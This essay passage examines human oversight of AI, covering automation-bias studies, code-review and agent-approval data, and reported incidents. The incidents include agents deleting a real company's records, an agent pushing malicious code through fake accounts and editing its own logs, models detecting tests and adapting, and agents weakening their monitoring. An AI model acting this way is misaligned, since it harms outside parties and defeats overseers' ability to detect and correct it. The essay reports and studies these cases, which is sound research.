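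### Hiring and lending with a biased AI

In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment on human oversight with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

First, 528 members of the public acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes. They also received a loan that tripled in value and could return as much of it as they liked. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. They knew each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Those who hired were paid for every sum that one of their chosen applicants had got right, and those who lent earned what one of their borrowers had paid back.

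About a third of the professionals chose without AI help. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals did not defer much to either AI. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the biased one. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice.

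Oversight didn't remove the bias. Professionals who chose without AI tended to favour women, while those who used the fair AI showed no gender preference and those who used the biased AI tended to favour men. The biased AI also made professionals less likely to choose Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

The professionals frequently overruled the AI without correcting its bias, partly because they were following their own preferences. An organisation that measures oversight by how often people reject the system's advice would have mistaken this for good oversight.

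The experiment paid people for picking good performers but not for being fair. The biased AI was more accurate than the fair one (over 91% against under 85%), so participants had a financial reason to follow it. Real employers may create similar incentives. In interviews afterwards, 13 participants described their role as representing their employer and showed no wish to challenge its guidelines. Such reviewers may have the power to reject a biased recommendation but lack the intentions that oversight needs.

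The AI influenced people more strongly in a University of Washington experiment. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants picked three of five job candidates, four of whom had equal credentials. The researchers simulated the AI to control how biased it was, and participants' choices mirrored its bias.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

Diagnosis is a clearer test than hiring because the researchers know the right answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 doctors, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. The researchers inserted clinically significant errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for one group but not the other.

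NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, and that those given flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. All the doctors had taken a training course, roughly the kind an employer might buy to meet the AI Act's training requirements. The course did not fully protect them from bad advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

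An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows how much accuracy wrong advice can cost. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, alongside suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives these results:

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
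|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists were misled least by the AI's wrong suggestions, but they still misread more than half of the mammograms it had mislabelled. A good commercial product should make far fewer errors than this simulated one, which would expose patients to fewer bad suggestions but give radiologists even less reason to doubt those that remained.

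Some doctors are harder to mislead. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that fluent explanations of wrong AI answers cut accuracy by about 21% in an experiment, but experienced physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did. Perhaps expertise protects people mainly when they can reach a firm opinion of their own, which is hard with some mammograms even without AI, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

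### Code review at twice the volume

Programmers submit their work as pull requests, proposed changes to a program that a colleague usually reviews before the team merges them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that wanted to use AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer. By April 2026, ten months after the company set the target, each active developer was submitting about twice as many as in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of these pull requests as AI-authored. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise.

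Human review changed a lot, though.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. If the percentages cover the same periods as these totals, reviewers left written comments on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no human reviewed grew to about nine times its earlier level.

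The median reviewer's approvals without comments roughly doubled, while reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. Most of the extra reviews left no evidence that anyone had read the code closely, though a careful reviewer may have nothing to add to good code.

The steady reversion rate is good news, but it is weak evidence about whether review catches errors. A team reverts a change only if someone notices a problem, traces it to that change, and decides to undo the change rather than repair it. The rate therefore excludes security holes that nobody has found and code that works today but that nobody will understand next year. He and colleagues had no data on defects or outages. The rate also hides a rise in reversions per developer, to 1.4 times the earlier level according to their model, because total output grew faster.

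They also looked for bug fixes and found that in the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to submit a fix than a new feature in the same project. This check is coarse, but together with the reversion rate it is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. The automated reviews may have caught what people no longer looked for. Or human review may never have prevented many reversions, in which case the company lost little by doing less of it.

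Similar changes may be under way elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no traces of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests that did. Weighting the figures by contributor removes the gap, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many AI agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before they had such tools.

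### Approving what a coding agent does

Coding agents may also show the user a permission prompt before running a command or changing a file. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93%.

If 97% of an agent's commands are safe, an attentive user will approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To find out whether people were checking, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

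Anthropic also ran the same commands past an automatic check, which blocked 937 of them, or 89.0%. The testers caught six that the check had missed, so adding their review to the check would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with its own automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, and people may be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with these results but hard to interpret. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different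 kinds of work.

Developers' own accounts are only slightly more flattering. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all AI-written code often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Of the developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of the others. Heavy users may hear about more incidents, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted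 for how often and how long people had used agents.

Approval prompts are partly to blame when user review fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt had not made the consequences clear. For instance, a prompt may show a short, routine-looking command that runs a script without showing the script's contents, so the user can refuse but lacks the facts needed to decide.

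### Asking less often

Toolmakers have responded by reducing the number of approval requests. One method is a sandbox, which confines the agent to certain folders and approved internet servers. The agent can work freely inside these limits and needs approval only to go beyond them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced this approach for Claude Code and gave "approval fatigue" as a reason.

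A second method is to let the user approve a whole plan instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes this method in agents including the coding agent Devin. People seem to engage more with plans. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual requests. Many of those rejections may be about taste and not safety, but a user who asks for a different plan has at least read the first one.

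The third method is the automatic check that Anthropic made the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. It allows safe actions, blocks risky ones, and returns control to the user after blocking three in a row. Gomes and McPeak describe a similar feature in Cursor, a rival tool, and give the same reason for it, that people stop reading prompts carefully after enough of them.

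By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or turned off approval prompts for shell commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving everything to stepping in when something looks wrong, much as a self-checkout attendant does.

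Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The rules that participants wrote in advance stopped less overreach than approving each action or leaving the review to a model. Participants had also explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

### 72 seconds for each case

A reviewer who handles 400 cases in an eight-hour day, without breaks, has 72 seconds for each:

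8 hours × 3,600 seconds ÷ 400 cases = 72 seconds

Suppose it takes 30 seconds to open the case, read the AI's recommendation and record a decision. That leaves 42 seconds to look for errors. Someone who reads 250 words a minute can read 175 words in that time, which is less than a page. The reviewer could notice a missing date of birth but would be unlikely to notice that a medical report on page six contradicts the recommendation.

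Some reviewers have worked much faster. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had first picked out claims where the treatment did not match the diagnoses Cigna accepted for it.

Cigna disputed the account, saying that the software checked the codes on common, low-cost procedures so that it could pay doctors sooner, and that the review never denied anyone care because it happened after treatment. A patient could still end up with the bill. Matching codes is much simpler than what most AI systems do, and a computer may do it well alone. But if a doctor's signature is supposed to add medical judgement, 1.2 seconds is not enough time to exercise it.

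### Ben Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He looked at policies on government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require. The rules then make a flawed system seem acceptable, because an agency can say that a person checks every decision. They also shift blame for the system's mistakes from the officials who bought it and the company that built it to the person who approved the decision.

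The reviewer with 72 seconds per case fits this description well. Officially, a qualified person approved each decision. If one turns out to be badly wrong, the agency can ask why that person didn't read the whole case file.

The law may not resolve this. Laux and Ruschemeier think that, for now, expert testimony is the only workable way to prove that automation bias influenced a decision. They also point out that people may disagree about what the right decision was. An employer and the company that supplied its hiring software may define fairness differently, and it is hard to blame a reviewer for missing an error if they don't know which definition to apply.

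Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts a system, that the system suits the decision and that the planned oversight works. This is practical, because the agency can test its reviewers with planted errors, as Anthropic did, and publish how many they caught before it tells the public that people are in control.

The argument is less convincing as a reason to remove reviewers altogether. Experienced physicians resisted wrong advice in at least one experiment, so review can work. Review also has purposes besides catching errors. *Better Together*, an article on the AI Act, connects human oversight with accountability, empathy and preventing discrimination. Someone whose benefits have stopped may want a person who can listen and explain, even if that person rarely finds a mistake. But an agency that values oversight for this reason should say so rather than present it as a safeguard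 against errors.

### What helps reviewers catch errors

Explanations are the most obvious aid, but they have a poor record. In a study of skin disease, apparently the one Columbia DBMI describes, non-experts trusted both correct and incorrect explanations and found vague ones more convincing. Clinicians did best when they saw only the AI's prediction, without an explanation, according to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that in an earlier experiment, systematically biased predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

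The Joint Research Centre's experiment is even more discouraging on this point. Its screens showed how much each characteristic had raised or lowered an applicant's grade, so people could see that the biased AI marked women down for being women, but they didn't correct for it.

Information that lets a reviewer check the output directly looks more promising. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which show which lines of code have changed, were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action. This is only a correlation, and careful developers may be more likely to read diffs. But it agrees with the air traffic experiment, in which a display of the aircraft's altitudes protected people from bad advice.

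Reviewers could also make their own judgement before they see the AI's. In a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, diagnostic accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the clinician did, a difference too small to matter. Clinicians with only conventional resources scored 75%. But going first should help reviewers most when the AI is wrong, and an average over all cases can hide that benefit. Most organisations would only have time to do this for a sample of cases, like the caseworker's every twentieth claim, or for the most serious ones.

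Giving reviewers more time per case also costs more, unless they see fewer cases. Suppose 20 of the 400 daily recommendations are wrong, and a reviewer with 72 seconds per case catches 30% of the errors, or six. If software refers only 80 cases, the reviewer has six minutes for each and might catch 75% of the errors among them. The benefit depends on which cases the software refers. At these rates, which are invented, the reviewer catches more errors than before only if the 80 cases include more than eight of the 20 wrong recommendations.

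| Cases reviewed | Errors among them | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| All 400, for 72 seconds each | 20 | 6 |
| 80, with good referrals | 16 | 12 |
| 80, with mediocre referrals | 8 | 6 |
| 80, chosen at random | 4 | 3 |

Good referrals double the number of errors caught with the same staff. But referring a fifth of the cases helps only if those cases contain more than two fifths of the errors. Software that assigns high confidence to wrong answers will not refer its worst mistakes. Similarly, a driverless car that has misread the road may not signal for help.

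Finally, reviewers need to find out whether they were right. The professionals the Joint Research Centre interviewed complained that they had no feedback on their own performance or the AI's, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend providing both, but their experiment tested neither.

It is often hard to give reviewers feedback on their decisions. A programmer may hear within hours that a change has broken something. A lender learns whether the people it accepted repay their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have. A reviewer who wrongly confirms a refusal therefore gets no feedback, like an attendant who overlooks a packet. To find out, the lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay.

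## Where the comparison between attendants and AI overseers fails

An attendant who doubts a bill can rescan the basket and know within minutes whether it is correct, but a lender that approves a few applicants it would normally refuse may wait years to learn whether they repay. Overseeing AI also differs from overseeing self-checkouts in how much harm an error does, how fast it takes effect and what tools the overseer has. Some of these differences make AI easier to oversee.

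### How long a check takes

Rescanning a basket of 31 items at five seconds each takes just over two and a half minutes. The attendant needs no special knowledge, and the result is clear because each item is either on the bill or not.

AI systems now do work that can take far longer to check than a self-checkout purchase. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates the tasks it gives models by how long a person would need to do them. Its latest results appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

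A task that takes a week to do can take less time to check. If an agent writes a program, someone can run it on hundreds of test cases in seconds. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can easily verify an answer. An overseer of such work may have an easier job than an attendant, although a test only finds the kinds of error that its writer thought of.

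Other work has no such test. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its own researchers had to score the designs and considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR included only a few tasks that depend on judgement, and one of its researchers told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are especially hard to quantify. If specialists in measuring AI find this difficult, an ordinary manager probably will too.

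Errors may also be more common in this kind of work. Faisal reports that OpenAI's models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, checkable tasks in METR's original set. The investor Ramez Naam calculated that models succeed 80% of the time on real-world tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. On METR's chart, the corresponding tasks would be 33 and 41 times as long, though these multiples are rough because the figures compare different kinds of work.

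When checks are slow, oversight requires many reviewers. Suppose an agent takes one day to write a report that would take an analyst a 40-hour week, and checking it properly takes four hours, a tenth of the analyst's time. One reviewer can check two reports a day, so a company with 100 such agents needs 50 reviewers. That is one reviewer for every two agents, a higher staffing ratio than Long Beach requires for self-checkouts.

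### What one error costs

A missed scan costs a shop about €2.50. If 3% of sales contain one, the expected cost is:

3% × €2.50 = 7.5 cents per sale

Now suppose that an AI system makes a severe error, costing €1 million, once in every 100,000 decisions. These figures are invented. The expected cost is:

1/100,000 × €1,000,000 = €10 per decision

The AI system errs 3,000 times less often than the shoppers, but its errors cost 133 times as much when averaged over all decisions. To match the self-checkout's average cost per decision, it would have to err only about once in 13 million decisions.

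High stakes justify more careful checking only if the check costs less than the losses it is expected to prevent. A check that catches half of these errors is worth at most €5 per decision, which buys five minutes of an expert's time at €60 an hour. If a proper check takes two hours, it costs €120, and checking every decision pays only if severe errors occur more than once in about 4,200 decisions. If they are rarer than that but still too costly to ignore, the organisation has to decide which cases to check fully.

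Average loss is also a more useful measure for a shop than for an AI system that can do severe harm. Items go unscanned every day across a supermarket chain, so its losses stay fairly steady and it can allow for them in its prices. A company that loses €1 million through a single error may not survive to benefit from the next 99,999 good decisions.

Some errors are also hard to reverse. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models gained access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The exercises should have had no internet connection, but someone had configured them wrongly. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the exercise's fictional target because their names were similar, and deleted some of the company's records. An attendant's mistakes rarely do that much damage to someone outside the shop.

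### Whether a person can act in time

An attendant can correct a missed scan until the shopper leaves, which may be a minute later. More generally, a person can prevent harm only if:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the effect is permanent

An AI agent can leave its overseer very little time to intervene. If the agent takes one action every three seconds, and the overseer needs 30 seconds to read an alert and press stop, the agent takes ten more actions before it stops. The AI Act's stop button would work as intended but still be too late if one of those actions sent a payment that nobody could reverse.

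An AI overseer has more time than a self-checkout attendant when the AI's recommendation, such as refusing a loan, takes effect only after a person approves it.

An incident in July 2026 illustrates both situations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring how well several models could solve hacking challenges and had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project unrelated to the test, and used fake accounts to press for its approval. The Chinese journalist 吕 (2026) reports in *英国AI安全机构披露：Anthropic与OpenAI模型在安全测试中失控* that a human reviewer on the project noticed the code and rejected it. The code needed the reviewer's approval, so there was time to look at it.

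AISI itself was slower to notice. Its agents' unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, according to a passage from the institute's technical report that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that its security team detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. Anthropic took even longer with one of its four incidents, finding it in August after it happened in January 2026. The runs in those four incidents involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so a person watching would have had plenty of time to intervene. The delay in these cases was in noticing, which is a familiar problem for attendants too.

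### How behaviour changes under observation

An attendant probably prevents some missed scans just by standing in view. The nearest equivalent in AI is a model detecting that it is being evaluated. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them. Such models may then give the answers that evaluators expect.

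UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduces the institute's research into why the July incident happened. In the full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put models into simulated copies of the situation. They took the model's summary of its work so far and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real person outside the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the target.

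With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although when asked directly it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models they compared often attacked despite giving similar answers.

The exception was Claude Opus 5.5. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that it behaved better partly because its reasoning more often mentioned that someone might be evaluating its alignment (whether it reliably acts as intended). Such awareness generally led models not to attack. AISI and Anthropic disagree about how much of the newer models' behaviour comes from this awareness and how much from better training, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

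If awareness of being tested explains the improvement, the test is like measuring shoppers' honesty only while an attendant stands beside them. That effect helps a shop, which wants shoppers to scan everything during the sale, but it makes the test result misleading for an evaluator, who wants to predict what a model will do in real use.

A model could also behave cautiously in real use because it mistakes real use for a test. Some models write that they are in a simulation when they are not. But this deterrent is unreliable because its effect depends on what sort of test the model infers. Mythos 5 often wrote that its targets were simulated and used this to justify continuing the attack.

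Observation may also make a model less candid. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. A shopper asked about an unscanned item might also be less candid in front of a queue, but the shop has other ways to find out what is in the bag.

Evaluators can try to make tests look like real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) did this well enough that models could not reliably tell the tests from real use. This may be getting harder, though, because in the later study the researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main comparison after it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

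Deterrence also requires the monitoring to keep working. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that AI agents had weakened their own monitoring. Shoppers can hide things from an attendant, but they can rarely change how the shop supervises them, so AI is harder to oversee in this respect.

### Faults that every copy repeats

Copies of one AI model share the same training, so a case that misleads one copy may well mislead the others, whereas a shopper who enters grapes as onions does not make the next shopper do the same. In the incident with the deleted records, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company.

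However, copies of a model do not always behave alike. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Copies also do not always work separately. 吕 reports that one agent in AISI's test left a public message offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge.

If a benefits agency makes a million decisions a year and 1% are wrong, it makes 10,000 errors, whether the decisions come from caseworkers or an AI system. Caseworkers' errors will usually affect many different kinds of claimant, and a claimant wrongly refused by one caseworker has a fair chance with another. A fault in the AI system might cause it to refuse every claimant who has a foreign pension, and to refuse them again if the same model handles the appeal. The fault could also appear in every office on the same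 day after a software update, much as a blackout caused hundreds of robotaxis to send requests for help at once.

The same repetition makes random checks more useful. If a fault is present in a share p of decisions, and someone checks n decisions at random, the chance of including at least one faulty decision is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault affects 1% of decisions, 300 checks have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%, chance of including at least one affected decision. The table shows how many checks give a 95% chance for faults that are more or less common, and how long those checks take at ten minutes each.

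| Share of decisions with the fault | Random checks needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 10 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 500 hours |
| 0.001% | About 300,000 | 50,000 hours |

The total number of decisions hardly matters, so 300 checks are enough whether a system makes ten thousand decisions or ten million. But the last row shows the rate of the €1 million error in the earlier example. Sampling finds common faults with few checks and is almost useless for finding very rare ones, however severe.

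The formula applies to shoppers as well, but an auditor who finds an error by an AI may be able to do more about it. A forgotten packet of cheese costs the shop €2.50 and is little help in predicting errors in the next basket. When a wrongful refusal comes from a shared fault, engineers may be able to trace the cause, and the agency can then look for everyone else with a foreign pension and correct those decisions too.

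All this assumes that reviewers recognise the fault whenever they see it. If they recognise it only 30% of the time, 300 checks have a 59% chance of revealing it, down from 95%, and they need about 1,000 checks to reach 95% again. If they never recognise it, perhaps because they hold the same mistaken belief about foreign pensions, no number of checks will help. Ten minutes per check may also be too short. If each check takes four hours, as for the analyst's report, 300 checks take 1,200 hours.

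### Logs, replays and automatic screening

Attendants work mostly from what they happen to see. An AI system can record everything it reads, writes and does, which gives an overseer much better access to the facts, at least after the event. This record has to be kept where the system cannot alter it. In AISI's incident, when someone questioned the malicious code, the agent edited the record of its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

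Software can search far more of these logs than people could. After its incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed about 77 years of full-time work. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four.

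Investigators can also replay a case by restarting the model from a chosen point, changing one piece of evidence and seeing whether it acts differently. A shop cannot do this with a shopper to find out whether a clearer sign would have prevented a theft. When Anthropic replayed its own Mythos 5 incident, clearer evidence that the internet was real barely changed the model's behaviour until that evidence was unambiguous. With Opus 4.7, clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to go ahead.

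People still have to interpret all this, and they can get it wrong. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. After more analysis, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased and that it had put too much weight on what Claude said it believed.

Screening software can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after it acts, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake, much as a second employee might trust a colleague's confirmation of a face match. Anthropic says its newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, catch this behaviour reliably, but it tested them on incidents it already knew about.

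The advantage may also shrink. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically use one AI agent to review another's actions and written reasoning. The institute's testing indicates that several properties that make this possible are weakening.

Even after good screening, people would still have many transcripts to read. If Claude had passed them one in every thousand of those 9.2 million transcripts, they would have had 9,200. Anthropic's four incidents comprised seven runs, so even if all seven were included, fewer than one in 1,000 of the transcripts people read would have come from a real incident. That is much lower than the 1% target rate at which people in the baggage-screening experiment missed four times as many targets.

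### Whether to keep the comparison

The best reason to drop the comparison is that inattention may not be the AI overseer's main problem. An attendant who has time to look can usually recognise an unscanned packet, but a reviewer with plenty of time can still approve a flawed research plan because they don't know enough to see the flaw, or trust a model that behaved well only because it detected the test. Self-control can't make up for the facts they lack. If missing information is the main problem, shorter shifts and fewer machines per person wouldn't solve it, and might wrongly convince an organisation that its oversight works.

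Attendants, however, have a simpler task than AI overseers and still struggle with it. The errors they look for involve physical objects, and a check takes minutes and requires no degree, yet 63% of those in Beck's survey could not monitor their machines effectively at busy times. Better software changes which cases reach a person but does not give that person more time, and whoever clears the alerts will still see mostly false ones and seldom hear about the errors they missed.

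This second argument is convincing when applied to people who watch agents live or work through a queue of alerts. It is much weaker for an auditor with complete logs, a month to work and 300 randomly chosen decisions, because no attendant has had those advantages. Evidence from self-checkout can show that a rushed expert review of long, open-ended work will fail, but it is little help in predicting whether a review with enough time would succeed.
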